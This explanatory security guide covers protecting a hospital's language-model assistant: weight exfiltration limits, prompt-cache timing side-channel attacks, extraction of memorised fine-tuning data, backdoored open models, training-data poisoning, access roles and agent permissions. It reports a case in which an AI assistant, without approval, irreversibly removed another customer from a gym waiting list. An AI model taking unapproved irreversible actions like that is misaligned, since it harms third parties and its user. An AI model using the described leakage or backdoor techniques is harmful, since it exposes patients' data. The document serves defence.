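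The 200 MB figure counts only the text. Many systems send an answer in fragments so that users can watch it appear, and each fragment has its own packaging data. At 500 fragments per answer and 200 bytes per fragment, an answer takes 100 KB and the day's total rises to 10 GB. A cap that allowed this would also let someone copy out the full model in two weeks. The hospital can send answers in larger pieces, or put a gateway next to the model that strips the packaging data. If each log record includes ten retrieved passages of 2 KB, the system also writes 2 GB a day to the log server. Each permitted route should therefore have its own limit, and the log server should have no route to the internet. The limits have to be enforced on equipment that the production servers can't reconfigure, which was one of the lessons OpenAI drew.

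Separating the environments does not stop an administrator from carrying the weights out on a disk. Backups of the weights need the same protection as the original file, and few people should have permanent access to either.

### Shared processors and prompt caches

Two programs can be assigned to separate environments and still run on the same hardware. Language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), whose memory holds prompts and answers during the calculation. ANSSI recommends keeping other business applications off the GPUs used by the AI system. Several models may share a GPU if they have the same sensitivity and security requirements. If the hospital uses virtual machines, it should reserve any hypervisors with GPU access for the AI system, or at least use hardware that restricts which virtual machine can read a GPU's memory.

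Sharing also opens side channels, through which an attacker learns about data from the effects of processing it, such as time or energy use. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) cites older attacks in which one virtual machine recovered a neighbour's data by monitoring the processor's cache or memory access patterns. The prompt cache in language models adds a new side channel. When a prompt begins with text that the server has recently processed, the server reuses the stored calculations and answers sooner. This helps the hospital, whose prompts all begin with the same standing instructions. If several customers share the cache, however, one of them can infer from a quick answer that another has recently sent the same text.

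*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) reports a test of 17 providers that found caching at eight and cache sharing between customers at seven. Sun and Xiao report in *Where the Savings Go* (2026) that commercial services now generally limit a cache to one organisation, workspace or account. Their experiments, published in November, show how much a shared cache can reveal.

Sun and Xiao studied how a cached text affects the speed of other requests. When a request matches cached text, the server skips some work, and every request waiting behind it starts sooner. On an idle server, a match of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) let each of 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker who sent the waiting requests can therefore detect the match even if the server hides the speed of the matching request. They scored the attack by its "advantage", the share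 of cached texts it identifies minus the share of uncached texts it wrongly reports as cached. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1.

With recorded traffic from real users running in the background, the attack reached at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) or more, at up to half the server's capacity. Timing the guess alone was close to useless, at between −0.03 and 0.19 for texts of 1,024 tokens at a quarter and half of capacity. In another test, which resembled the hospital's assistant, a victim asked questions of a system that searched 429 Wikipedia passages, and the attacker had to say which of four passages the search had returned first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server, 95% at a quarter of capacity and 85% at half, compared with 25% by chance.

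If the same thing happened at the hospital, someone with a copy of the HIV treatment protocol could tell that a colleague had just consulted it. But the attacker must already have the exact text, and in the Wikipedia test also knew when the victim was asking. The attacker learns that someone used a passage, but not who. The false alarm rate was below 0.61% with 95% confidence, so if one candidate text in 100 is really in the cache, a positive result is right at least 62% of the time. If only one in 1,000 is, that minimum falls to 14%. The advantage was only 0.14 to 0.45 for texts of 1,024 tokens on one other type of GPU, and it fell to between 0.66 and 0.98 at three quarters of capacity. The experiments ran on the researchers' own servers, so they do not show that any commercial service is currently vulnerable.

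The dependable defence is a separate cache for each group whose members may see one another's data. *Mirage* (2026) notes that this loses the time saved by reusing text that different users share. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid that loss by isolating only text that several users reuse in a suspicious way. It allowed up to 70% more reuse than a separate cache per user and cut response times by up to 30%. The system turns protection on only when the timing difference is large enough to exploit, and Pennas and colleagues found that the difference in a request's own response time vanishes on a busy server.

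Sun and Xiao found weaknesses in this approach. The waiting requests still reveal a match on a moderately busy server, and an attacker can detect the marks that CacheSolidarity puts on shared text with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. Random delays did little better, since they had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per answer to cut the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server. Sun and Xiao also proved that any speed-up a user can notice from other people's text gives away some information about that text, so a hospital should take the slower option.

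The assistant also has to pass each user's identity to the server. Otherwise the server treats the assistant as a single customer, and all 5,000 staff share one cache. On a busy server, the attack can require dozens of requests in under a tenth of a second. An ordinary user typing into a web page cannot easily send them that fast, but a program with direct access to the server can. A hospital's server is also nearly idle at night, when the researchers' method could recognise matches as short as 16 tokens.

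Giving each user a separate cache takes a manageable amount of extra computation. Suppose the standing instructions are 1,024 tokens long, which an eight-billion-parameter model took about 68 milliseconds to process in the experiment. Processing them again for all 100,000 daily prompts would take one GPU just under two hours. A 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly nine times as much computation, or about 17 GPU-hours. The real figure would be lower, since a user's second question can reuse the cache from the first. If it is still too much, the hospital can let members of a ward with identical access rights share a cache.

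Encryption does not close every side channel. *Mirage* mentions that the lengths of the fragments in an encrypted stream can leak information about an answer. Sending answers in larger pieces reduces both this leak and the packaging overhead.

### What separation costs and what it leaves open

The biggest expense is hardware. At Saint-Luc's price of $400,000 a server, the hospital group's two production servers cost $800,000. A third server for testing the same model brings the total to $1.2 million, and a fourth for training brings it to $1.6 million, though the training server would sit idle for most of the month. Under the hospital's classification rules, its fine-tuning examples contain no real patient data, so it can rent the training machines in a public cloud and buy only three servers.

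Staff time is harder to find. In 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. A hospital has a far smaller system to protect, but its staff still have to patch each environment, manage its accounts and check its connections. A hospital with two engineers may end up neglecting all three environments. If it can only maintain two, it should keep production separate and combine training with testing. This falls short of ANSSI's advice but protects the prompts and patient data. Approving each model also becomes more important, because an intruder in the combined environment could tamper with the tests as well as the weights.

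Even complete separation of the environments does not stop prompt injection, because the malicious text arrives in documents that the production system is supposed to read. It also does not keep memorised training text, such as patient letters, out of production, because that text is stored in the model's weights. A hash check will not detect it, since the check only confirms that the model file arrived unaltered. ANSSI therefore recommends training a model only on data that its users may legitimately see.

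## Deciding which data may be used for fine-tuning

ANSSI advises training only on data that users may legitimately see. This is hard to apply when an assistant has 5,000 users and the hospital group's documents have many different sets of readers. The group needs a rule that a program can apply to each of its 20,000 candidate examples. It also needs to know how much a model might reveal if somebody ignores the rule.

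### How permissions disappear in training

The storage software checks a document's access list whenever someone opens the file, but training software does not use that list. For each token in each training example, it feeds the preceding text to the model, measures the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. After training, each weight reflects many thousands of these adjustments, and no weight belongs to a particular document. A server can still check who is calling the model, but it can only grant or refuse access to the whole model.

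In *Position* (2025), Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft point out that a model trained on a restricted pay policy can leak it without repeating it word for word. A paraphrase reveals as much, so tests that look only for exact copies will underestimate the leak.

### What researchers have extracted from fine-tuned models

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on web text, generate large amounts of text and used membership inference to pick out passages from its training data. Nasr and colleagues later extracted gigabytes of training text from several models and bypassed ChatGPT's safety training. But attempts to tell whether a large model trained on a particular text often fail, because these models make few passes over enormous data sets. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that fine-tuning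 uses far smaller data sets, often with several passes, which leaves a much stronger trace of each example.

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, measured how often fine-tuned models reproduce phone numbers from their training data. They used emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and fine-tuned two small open models on 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 that contained a phone number. Half of the 2,000 appeared in the training data only once. They then gave each model the text that preceded a phone number and let it continue. For numbers that appeared once, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced every digit in 33.5% of cases and Qwen-2.5-1.5B in 44.8%.

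An attacker also needs to know which answers are real, and the models' confidence was a good guide. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect number, the models had assigned the higher probability to the correct one about 91% of the time. ANSSI recommends returning only text to users, never prediction scores. This makes the check harder, but an attacker can still roughly estimate the probability by asking the same question many times.

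An outsider would probably do worse at the hospital, because the researchers had the exact text before each number, which an attacker would rarely have. Enron's emails have also been public for years, so some of the numbers may already have been in the models' original training data, and the paper gives no extraction rate for the models before fine-tuning.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 real German discharge summaries from a university hospital in Munich to write the follow-up plan from the rest of the report. Names appeared in the text the models read but not in the plans they learned to write. The researchers then prompted the models with the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter.

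A Llama model with one billion parameters completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards, but the 91 correct completions came from only 15 different names, and the average over repeated runs was about 46. With eight billion parameters, the count fell from 83 to 48. Many of the correct completions are probably guesses, since common surnames are easy to guess from a first letter. Even so, the smaller model's result suggests that patient names can enter the weights even when the task does not need them.

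Long texts are harder to recover word for word. In a pilot test described in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025), researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on a public set of instructions and answers and sent it 10,000 queries, none of which returned a training answer exactly. At some point the model would choose a different word, and the rest of the answer would then differ too. A phone number has only a few digits where this can happen, so short identifiers are more exposed.

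Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, studied which training choices make memorisation worse. In one test, they trained models to diagnose clinical cases that each carried an invented patient identifier, then asked for the diagnosis from the identifier alone. Across their tests, models memorised more when the training set was smaller or the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) was higher. Memorisation also kept rising long after the models stopped improving on new examples. Ending training when that improvement stopped prevented much of it.

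Early stopping helped least with rare examples. In a set of 2,000 synthetic job applications, the researchers included 20 with a random number that the model could only memorise. The other 1,980 kept the overall score improving for several more passes, and because each pass repeated the 20, the model memorised them almost perfectly. At the hospital, the 20 could be letters about a rare disease among thousands of routine ones, and those letters are also the easiest to trace to a patient.

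Attackers who can influence the training are even more successful. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports that the supplier of an open model can hide a backdoor in it that later releases fine-tuning queries, up to 94.9% of them under ideal conditions. The hospital starts from someone else's model, in which case ANSSI suggests auditing the model or keeping it out of critical applications.

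### The all-documents rule

Bhatt and colleagues propose that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they are authorised to read every document in its fine-tuning data. If the model M was fine-tuned on the documents d₁ to dₙ, then

users(M) = readers(d₁) ∩ readers(d₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(dₙ).

If a nurse may open every document used to train a model, the model can't reveal anything from them that she couldn't have read anyway, however much it memorised and however she words her prompts. This assumes that the original model was trained on public data and that the access lists are correct. Bhatt and colleagues extend the principle to documents that an assistant retrieves. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) instead trains models to answer according to the user's role, but then the model has to decide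 what each user may see.

ANSSI's recommendation 18 is similar but looser. Its title refers to data that users can legitimately access, but its text recommends data whose sensitivity level is consistent with the users' access rights. A ward manager and a payroll officer may both be allowed to open confidential files, but not the same ones. A model trained on confidential files from both departments would pass a check on sensitivity levels but could still show each of them the other's files. Checking users' access to each document prevents this.

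The rule supports two decisions the hospital has already made. It has one model for all 5,000 staff, so it can train the model only on documents that all of them may read, which excludes confidential files. Original patient letters are even less suitable, because doctors may open only their own patients' records. Nobody may read all 20,000 letters, so nobody could be allowed to use a model trained on them.

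### Finding documents and groups that match

The hospital could use some confidential files if it trained separate models for separate groups. Bhatt and colleagues treat this choice as a graph problem, in which a line joins a document to a staff group if the group may read it. A model is safe only if every document in its training data is joined to every group that uses the model. Documents and groups joined in this way form a biclique.

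If an administrator names the groups that should have the model, the task is easy. A program goes through the files once and keeps those that all the named groups may read. If nobody has chosen the groups, the program can look for the biclique with the most lines, which balances the number of documents against the number of groups. Finding the largest one is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large case, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut:

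1. Take each distinct access list in the file store as a starting set of groups.
2. Find every document that all of those groups may read.
3. Add any other group that may also read all of those documents.
4. Discard results with too few documents or groups, and keep the one with the most lines.

Suppose the hospital has six documents and four groups. All groups may read documents 1 and 5, a hand hygiene policy and a fire procedure. Only doctors and nurses may read documents 2, 3 and 6, which are reviews of medication errors, and only HR and finance may read document 4, a pay budget. There are three distinct access lists, so the program finds three possible models.

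| Model for | Training documents | Groups | Permission links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and nurses | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 2 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| All staff | 1, 5 | 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| HR and finance | 1, 4, 5 | 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 |

The program picks the clinical model. If the administrator requires at least three groups, it picks the all-staff model instead, and the medication reviews stay out of training.

The shortcut can miss the best answer. Suppose one document is open to doctors, nurses and HR, and another to doctors, nurses and finance. Starting from either list, the program finds one document shared with three groups, which makes three links. Choosing both documents for doctors and nurses would make four, but the program never tests that option because no document has exactly that access list. Bhatt and colleagues argue that such misses are unlikely in large organisations, where a few lists usually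 govern most files. Having few lists also keeps the search fast. With 200 distinct lists and 400,000 files, the program makes 80 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes.

Counting links also gives every group equal weight, although nursing may have 2,000 members and finance 40. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding weights for important users or documents in future work.

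A model's weights stay the same when access permissions change after training. Suppose the hospital restricts access to one document in 10,000 each month. With 20,000 training documents, the chance that at least one is affected in a given month is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The hospital therefore has to keep a list of each model's training documents, compare it regularly with the current access lists, and withdraw the model from any group that has lost access to one of the documents. Monthly retraining would limit the disruption. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that handling access lists that change or contain errors needs further work.

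The researchers who proposed the rule also have a commercial interest in it, since their employer sells Copilot Tuning, a product based on it. The rule's logic holds regardless of who proposes it, but their paper does not measure how much useful data the rule excludes or how well the resulting models perform.

Microsoft says the product leaves out any file that the chosen security groups cannot open, and that it suggests other groups that could safely be added. According to its product overview, tuned agents return only information that users are authorised to access. In its FAQ, Microsoft more cautiously recommends treating each model as a copy of its training data, because the model stays the same when someone changes or deletes the original file. A customer needs at least 5,000 Copilot licences, so the hospital group would have to buy one for every employee. According to itelio's *Microsoft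 365 Copilot* (2026), which reproduces a Microsoft notice from April, the service also stores snapshots of the customer's SharePoint files, and those copies belong on the data map as well.

### Removing personal data and duplicates

Bhatt and colleagues reject several other defences because none guarantees that unauthorised users can't obtain restricted information. Software can remove names and identifiers before training, for example, but a merger plan or a draft policy may be sensitive without naming anyone. A filter on the model's answers can't detect whether an answer came from a document the user isn't allowed to read.

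Removing personal data is still worth doing. In the Munich experiment, the follow-up plans did not depend on the patients' names, so deleting the names should reduce quality only slightly. Finding every name is difficult, however. If each of 20,000 letters contains five names and the software finds 99% of them, 1,000 names remain. Szep and colleagues combined search patterns, a language model and manual checks to find the names in their discharge summaries, but still list the quality of that labelling as a limitation of their study. The risk of missing names supports the hospital's decision to train only on letters rewritten to describe invented patients.

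Al Sahili and colleagues provide stronger evidence for removing duplicates. When a phone number appeared five times in training instead of once, the success rate for extracting it rose from 33.5% to 73.6% for Llama and from 44.8% to 94.4% for Qwen. Removing duplicates would cut the leak by about half in this test but leave a third or more of the numbers exposed.

Szep and colleagues found a much weaker link, with the frequency of a name in the discharge summaries explaining less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only at a learning rate ten times higher. The two results are compatible because Al Sahili and colleagues repeated whole emails, with the same text before the number each time, whereas a patient's name can appear in many different sentences. Removing duplicates should therefore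 help most with copied letters and templates.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these alternatives that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two data sets that differ in one example, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

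Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more protection. The other parameter, δ, is the allowance for failure, which was 0.00001 in the Munich experiments. During training, the software caps each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise.

The strength of the protection depends heavily on ε. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular patient's letter was in the training data. Ignoring δ, access to the model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. The attacker's estimate can therefore rise to at most 7% with ε = 2, but 97% with ε = 8. The higher figure is hardly a useful limit, although real attacks may fall well short of it.

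Bhatt and colleagues object that organisations often need a large ε to keep the model useful. They also note that the standard guarantee covers one example at a time, while a secret may be spread over many. If ten letters describe the same patient, the ε for all ten is ten times as large, so an ε of 2 becomes 20, and e²⁰ is about 485 million.

Differential privacy had mixed results in the Munich experiments. The table shows single training runs on the discharge summaries. Quality measures how closely the generated plan resembles the doctor's, with 1 as the best score. The "names" columns count how many names the model completed correctly when given the 50 preceding tokens and the first letter.

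| | Quality, 1 billion parameters | Names | Quality, 8 billion parameters | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.52 | 25 | 0.40 | 83 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.71 | 91 | 0.74 | 48 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 0.70 | 30 | 0.72 | 50 |
| Unlearning | 0.67 | 31 | 0.64 | 51 |
| Preference training | 0.71 | 31 | 0.70 | 3 |

On the small model, differential privacy barely reduced quality and, over repeated runs, cut the number of completed names by about 40%. Szep and colleagues considered it the most stable method there, and nobody needs to mark the names first. But the number of different names fell only from 14 to 13, and on the larger model it had no effect on this count. Quality fell much more on other data. On synthetic financial texts, accuracy at sorting documents fell from 87% to 75% with ε = 6 and to 66% with ε = 2, while the model still completed over 90% as many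 names as without differential privacy. With only 2,553 pathology reports for training, differential privacy lowered the score for extracting information from 0.86 to 0.55.

The other two methods in the table work after fine-tuning. In unlearning, engineers train the model further to make it less likely to output chosen names. In preference training, they train it on pairs of texts to prefer the version with the personal details masked. Preference training did best on the larger model, but it comes with no guarantee, and the names may still be in the weights, where someone who stole the model could look for them by other means. Szep and colleagues found that no method removed the leak entirely.

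Ustaomeroglu and colleagues are harder on differential privacy. In their tests, it brought memorisation down to the level of an untrained model only after losing most of the benefit of fine-tuning. They propose a method, called TRAP, that uses a second model trained on the other half of the data. For each token, they compare the probabilities that the two models give it:

advantage = log p(token | main model) − log p(token | second model).

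Both models can learn how a diagnosis follows from symptoms, so the main model's advantage on that pattern stays near zero. Only the main model has seen a particular patient's identifier, so its advantage on the identifier is large, and training penalises it. On the 20 random numbers among 2,000 job applications, the penalty removed nearly all the measurable memorisation with almost no loss of quality. The result is promising, but it comes from the method's own inventors, some of whom work at NVIDIA. They offer no formal guarantee, have not tested an attacker who adapts to the defence, and warn that 20 examples are too few to rank the best methods. The finished model also learns from only half of the data.

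These methods are a useful supplement to the hospital's all-documents rule, which protects documents from the hospital's own users but not from an outsider who steals the adapter file. An outsider can extract less from the file if the model has memorised less. Early stopping, a low learning rate and removing duplicates take little effort, so the hospital should use all three. Differential privacy is harder to justify when the examples are already open to all staff and contain no real patients.

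### Training on prompts and answers

Engineers who want to retrain the model on stored conversations must decide who may read them. ANSSI wants organisations to reconsider access rights at every retraining and to decide during design when they will retrain and on which data.

Some products retrain on users' reactions as a normal part of tuning. Microsoft describes how a model can learn from feedback in Copilot Tuning. If users approve an answer about holiday policy, training reinforces that answer for similar questions. This is harmless if everyone may read the policy. But a consultant might approve a good summary of one patient's record, and training on that approval would make the model more likely to repeat it.

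If the hospital treats each conversation as a document, the all-documents rule prevents anyone from using a model trained on conversations from two different people. Only the nurse who asked a question may read the conversation, and only as long as she may also read the passages the assistant retrieved for her, so nobody may read both conversations. The hospital should keep all original conversations out of training, even those that look harmless, because nobody can check them all.

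Automatic reuse also carries the same poisoning risk as online learning. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that 100 poisoned examples let attackers extract about 6% to 7.5% of the training data almost word for word, and that this rate barely changed when the data set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. At 20 prompts a day, one employee, or someone using a stolen account, could supply 100 examples in a working week.

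The hospital can still learn from the conversations. A reviewer with permission to read patient data goes through a sample and notes where the assistant did badly, such as discharge letters that leave out the next appointment. Clinicians then write new examples of the task about invented patients, using only documents that all staff may read. At ten minutes each, 200 examples take about 33 hours. The reviewer's notes must not quote the conversations, or a patient's details could reach the training data.

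## Setting roles for staff, service accounts and agents

Several of the hospital group's safeguards depend on one person's decision, such as approving a model for release or lowering the label on a masked letter. The group therefore has to decide what each person and program may do. The assistant signs in to the document store with its own account, which can easily become the most powerful account in the hospital.

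### Writing the role table

An operation belongs in the role table if it could expose restricted data or change how the assistant behaves. The security team writes the table in four steps:

1. List these operations.
2. For each one, name the role whose regular work requires it. Anyone who needs it once a year can ask a person in that role.
3. Name a different role to approve it.
4. List the people in each role and check that nobody can approve their own work.

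For the hospital group, the result might look like this.

| Operation | Who does it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the fine-tuning examples | Model engineers | Data steward |
| Start retraining | Model engineers | Data steward |
| Change which folders the index covers | Index manager | Owner of the documents |
| Alter the filters | Platform administrators | Security officer |
| Connect a new tool | Platform administrators | Security officer |
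| Release a model | Platform administrators | Clinical safety lead |
| Read the logs | Log reviewers | Data protection officer |
| Assign people to roles | Identity administrators | Security officer |

Six model engineers and two people in each of the other eight specialist roles hold privileges, a total of 22 out of 5,000 staff. The document owners are ordinary department heads. Platform administrators install models but can't choose them, because the clinical safety lead approves each file. Model engineers have no role in production. Log reviewers should hold no other role, or they could review their own changes.

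The fourth step enforces separation of duties, the rule that nobody both makes a change and approves it. The rule applies to people, while the table lists roles. For every operation, the hospital needs

(people who can do it) ∩ (people who can approve it) = ∅.

If a model engineer stands in for the data steward, the table of roles stays the same, but she can now approve her own retraining requests. Software can check that nobody holds both roles whenever somebody joins one. A hospital with two engineers can't meet this condition and has to settle for a weaker rule that nobody approves their own requests. The two engineers then approve each other's work, which catches mistakes as long as both read the requests.

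Requiring a second person makes an attack much harder, though it is difficult to say by how much. If an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any given account in a year, the chance of taking over two particular accounts is one in 10,000, provided the two events are independent. They rarely are, since the same phishing email may reach both people. Identity administrators need particular attention, because an administrator who can assign herself any role in effect holds all of them.

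Ordinary users need roles too. *Layer 3*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists four example roles: people who evaluate new models in an isolated test area, people with general access, people who may use models fine-tuned on the company's own data, and people who may use expensive specialised models. The hospital can merge the second and third because it trained its model only on documents that all staff may read. If it later trained a separate model for doctors and nurses, that model would need its own role, with exactly the members that the all-documents rule allows.

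### Accounts for privileged work

ANSSI asks for dedicated accounts and expiring credentials. For retraining, this means the engineer has an everyday account for email and the assistant, and a second account that works only on an administration computer without email or web browsing. She uses the second account to request a retraining run and names the data set by its hash. Once the data steward approves the run, the system issues a credential that can start only that job and expires after two hours.

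A malicious email attachment can therefore take over her everyday laptop without reaching the training environment. Her administrator access is also short-lived, which leaves less to steal. A permanent administrator account works 8,760 hours a year, while 50 approved two-hour jobs need access for only 100 hours, or about 1% of that time. An attacker who already controls the administration computer can wait for the next job, so that computer must not double as an office machine. The hospital also needs an emergency account for times when the approver doesn't answer the phone, with a sealed password and an alarm that goes off whenever somebody uses the account.

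Release software needs the same limits on its permissions as people do, because it can install things in production. ANSSI asks for least privilege in the tools that build and deploy the system, meaning each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. ANSSI also strongly advises against using generative AI to write whole blocks of code for modules that manage access rights, so engineers should write the hospital's permission checks themselves.

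### When roles multiply

Roles work well for 22 specialists but less well for deciding which patients a nurse may read about, because the answer depends on her ward, her contract and whether she is on shift. With 12 professions, 40 wards and three types of contract, the hospital would need up to 12 × 40 × 3 = 1,440 roles, or one for every 3.5 employees. Separating day and night shifts would double that to 2,880. Administrators cannot keep so many roles accurate, so they tend to grant broad ones. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post from August 2026, still lists broad role-based permissions as a problem and attributes it to old technology, permissions that pile up over time and poor implementation.

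Attribute-based access control replaces the long list of roles with rules about facts, or attributes. One rule can cover every ward:

allow reading if profession is nurse or doctor, and ward(user) = ward(patient), and the user is on shift.

The hospital then maintains 57 attribute values (12 + 40 + 3 + 2) instead of 2,880 roles. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists one attribute-based standard, Next Generation Access Control, among those under consideration for agents. This standard represents users, objects, attributes and policies as a single graph and can update a policy when an event occurs, such as the end of a shift.

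Attributes have drawbacks that their supporters can underrate. Anyone can read the list of people in a role, but to find out who may open a given record under an attribute rule, a program has to test all 5,000 staff, and the answer changes at the next shift. The source of the attributes also controls access. A clerk who can edit the "ward" field in the personnel database can give anyone access to that ward's patients, and if personnel records lag by two weeks, a nurse who changes wards keeps her old access for two weeks. The hospital should use roles for operations on the system and attributes for access to patients. A role with only one or two members, or with a ward in its name, is a warning sign that the role may be standing in for an attribute.

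### The over-privileged service account

A service account is one that a program uses to sign in. The hospital's indexing program needs a service account with very broad rights, because it has to read all 400,000 files to build the index. This becomes a problem when the assistant uses the same account to answer questions, as in the example of the receptionist and her colleague's personnel file. If she is allowed to open 20,000 files, her question still runs with rights to all 400,000.

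A confused deputy is a trusted program with broad rights that carries out a request for somebody who lacks them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with American, Canadian, British and New Zealand partners, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical procurement agent. A company gives the agent access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because a trusted account did everything.

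The hospital should begin by splitting the account in two. The indexing account can read every file, but it runs only on the indexing server and never answers users. The account that answers questions has no standing right to read documents. A bought product can have the same problem, so ANSSI wants an outside AI tool's rights first reviewed as soon as the organisation activates it, in case the defaults are too open. Regular reviews follow because updates can also change what the tool may access.

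### Requests that carry the user's identity

To answer a question, the assistant borrows a small part of the user's own rights for a few minutes. With OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting access, this can work as follows:

1. The nurse signs in, and the hospital's identity service gives the assistant's interface a token, a signed digital pass that states who she is and when it expires.
2. When she asks a question, the assistant sends the identity service her token together with proof of its own identity.
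3. The identity service checks that the assistant may act for her and issues a new token. It names both the nurse and the assistant, works only for document search, permits only reading and expires after five minutes.
4. The search service verifies the token and applies the nurse's permissions to the documents.

The rights behind any request are then

rights(request) = rights(user) ∩ rights(assistant) ∩ rights(task).

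A doctor may read and change the records of 30 patients. The assistant may read records but not change them, and the task concerns one patient. The token issued for the request therefore only allows reading that patient's record, even if the model gets confused or someone has tricked it. An ordinary server can easily issue these tokens at about 2.8 prompts a second.

The token has to name the assistant as well as the nurse. Saxe, Lombardo and colleagues (2025) object that agents' actions often can't be distinguished from the user's own, and recommend replacing this impersonation with explicit delegation. When a record changes, the hospital needs to know whether a doctor changed it or a program did so on the doctor's behalf. NIST also warns against letting people give agents their passwords, and mentions health information as an area where proof of who did what is essential.

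Many quick prototypes instead use an API key, which is a fixed password for a program. Anyone who finds the key in a configuration file can use it, and it usually gives access to everything the service offers. A thief can use a year-long key for up to 105,120 times as long as a five-minute token. Tokens can leak too, but an extension to OAuth makes the sender prove possession of a private key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens.

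Short-lived access also limits the damage from outdated permission decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe agents that check permissions at start-up and keep relying on the result, and recommend a central service that decides on every request. ANSSI similarly wants each connection to another application to check both who the caller is and whether the caller may use the resource.

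Delegation, where an assistant acts with its user's permissions, does not fix bad permissions, such as a salary folder open to all staff. It also does not stop prompt injection. An assistant that follows a hidden instruction in a referral letter does so with the rights of the doctor who asked the question, and a senior doctor's rights can be wide. The assistant therefore needs fewer rights than its user, especially when it can take actions.

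### What an agent may do

According to ANSSI, a generative AI system must not automatically carry out critical actions, such as bank transactions, creating privileged users or anything that physically affects people. ANSSI also recommends limiting or even prohibiting automatic actions when the system handles input that the organisation doesn't control, such as web pages or incoming email.

The hospital can implement both limits in ordinary code. Each document in the index has a label showing its origin, and a referral letter counts as outside text even after the hospital has filed it. Once outside text enters a conversation, the program sets a flag that the model cannot switch off and that stays on until the conversation ends.

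| Tool | Only the hospital's own text so far | After outside text |
|---|---|---|
| Search ward protocols | Automatic | Automatic |
| Draft an email | Automatic | Automatic |
| Add a reminder to the user's calendar | Automatic | User confirms |
| Send an email to a colleague | User confirms | User sends the draft from the mail program |
| Change a prescription or delete a record | No such tool | No such tool |

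The last row is the safest, since a model cannot misuse a tool it does not have. In the second row, a draft can contain a link that leaks data when somebody clicks it, so the program should strip links from drafts it writes after reading outside text.

Confirmation only works if people read what they confirm. If the assistant asked permission for three steps in every prompt, staff would see 300,000 requests a day, or 60 each, and would soon click "allow" without reading them. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send a victim repeated login notifications until the victim accepts one. If the assistant asked only before sending or booking something, say in 2% of prompts, each employee would see one request every two or three days. NIST also mentions having the user approve a plan for the whole task at the start. Whichever approach the hospital picks, its designers, not the model,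 have to decide which actions need approval, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise.

A user who confirms her own request does not provide an independent check. For moderately risky actions, the six agencies suggest approval by several agents, and for the riskiest ones, approval by a human as well. Agreement between agents seems weak evidence that an action is safe, at least when they run on the same model, because a text that misleads one may mislead them all. A colleague's approval is slower but far more useful, and the delay should rarely matter in a hospital, where few actions are both urgent and fit to delegate to an assistant.

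GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an incident that ABC News reported on 10 August. An AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not undo. GovTech Review relates the case to goal misalignment, meaning that the assistant achieved the task in a way its user did not intend, so it is not purely an example of excessive permissions. However, a server that accepted changes only to the user's own bookings would have blocked the removal, whatever the assistant was trying to achieve. In the hospital, the equivalent would be an assistant that gets a patient an earlier scan by cancelling somebody else's.

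### Guidance on agents in 2026

The most restrictive advice in the six agencies' guidance, announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026), is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. Read literally, this rules out every tool in the table above, because the hospital treats all prompts as patient data. ANSSI's 2024 guide allows more if a person approves critical actions. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), written with BSI, the German cybersecurity agency, also recommends restricted access rights and human supervision of critical decisions. A reasonable compromise is to launch with searching and drafting only, and add the other tools one at a time once the logs show how staff use them.

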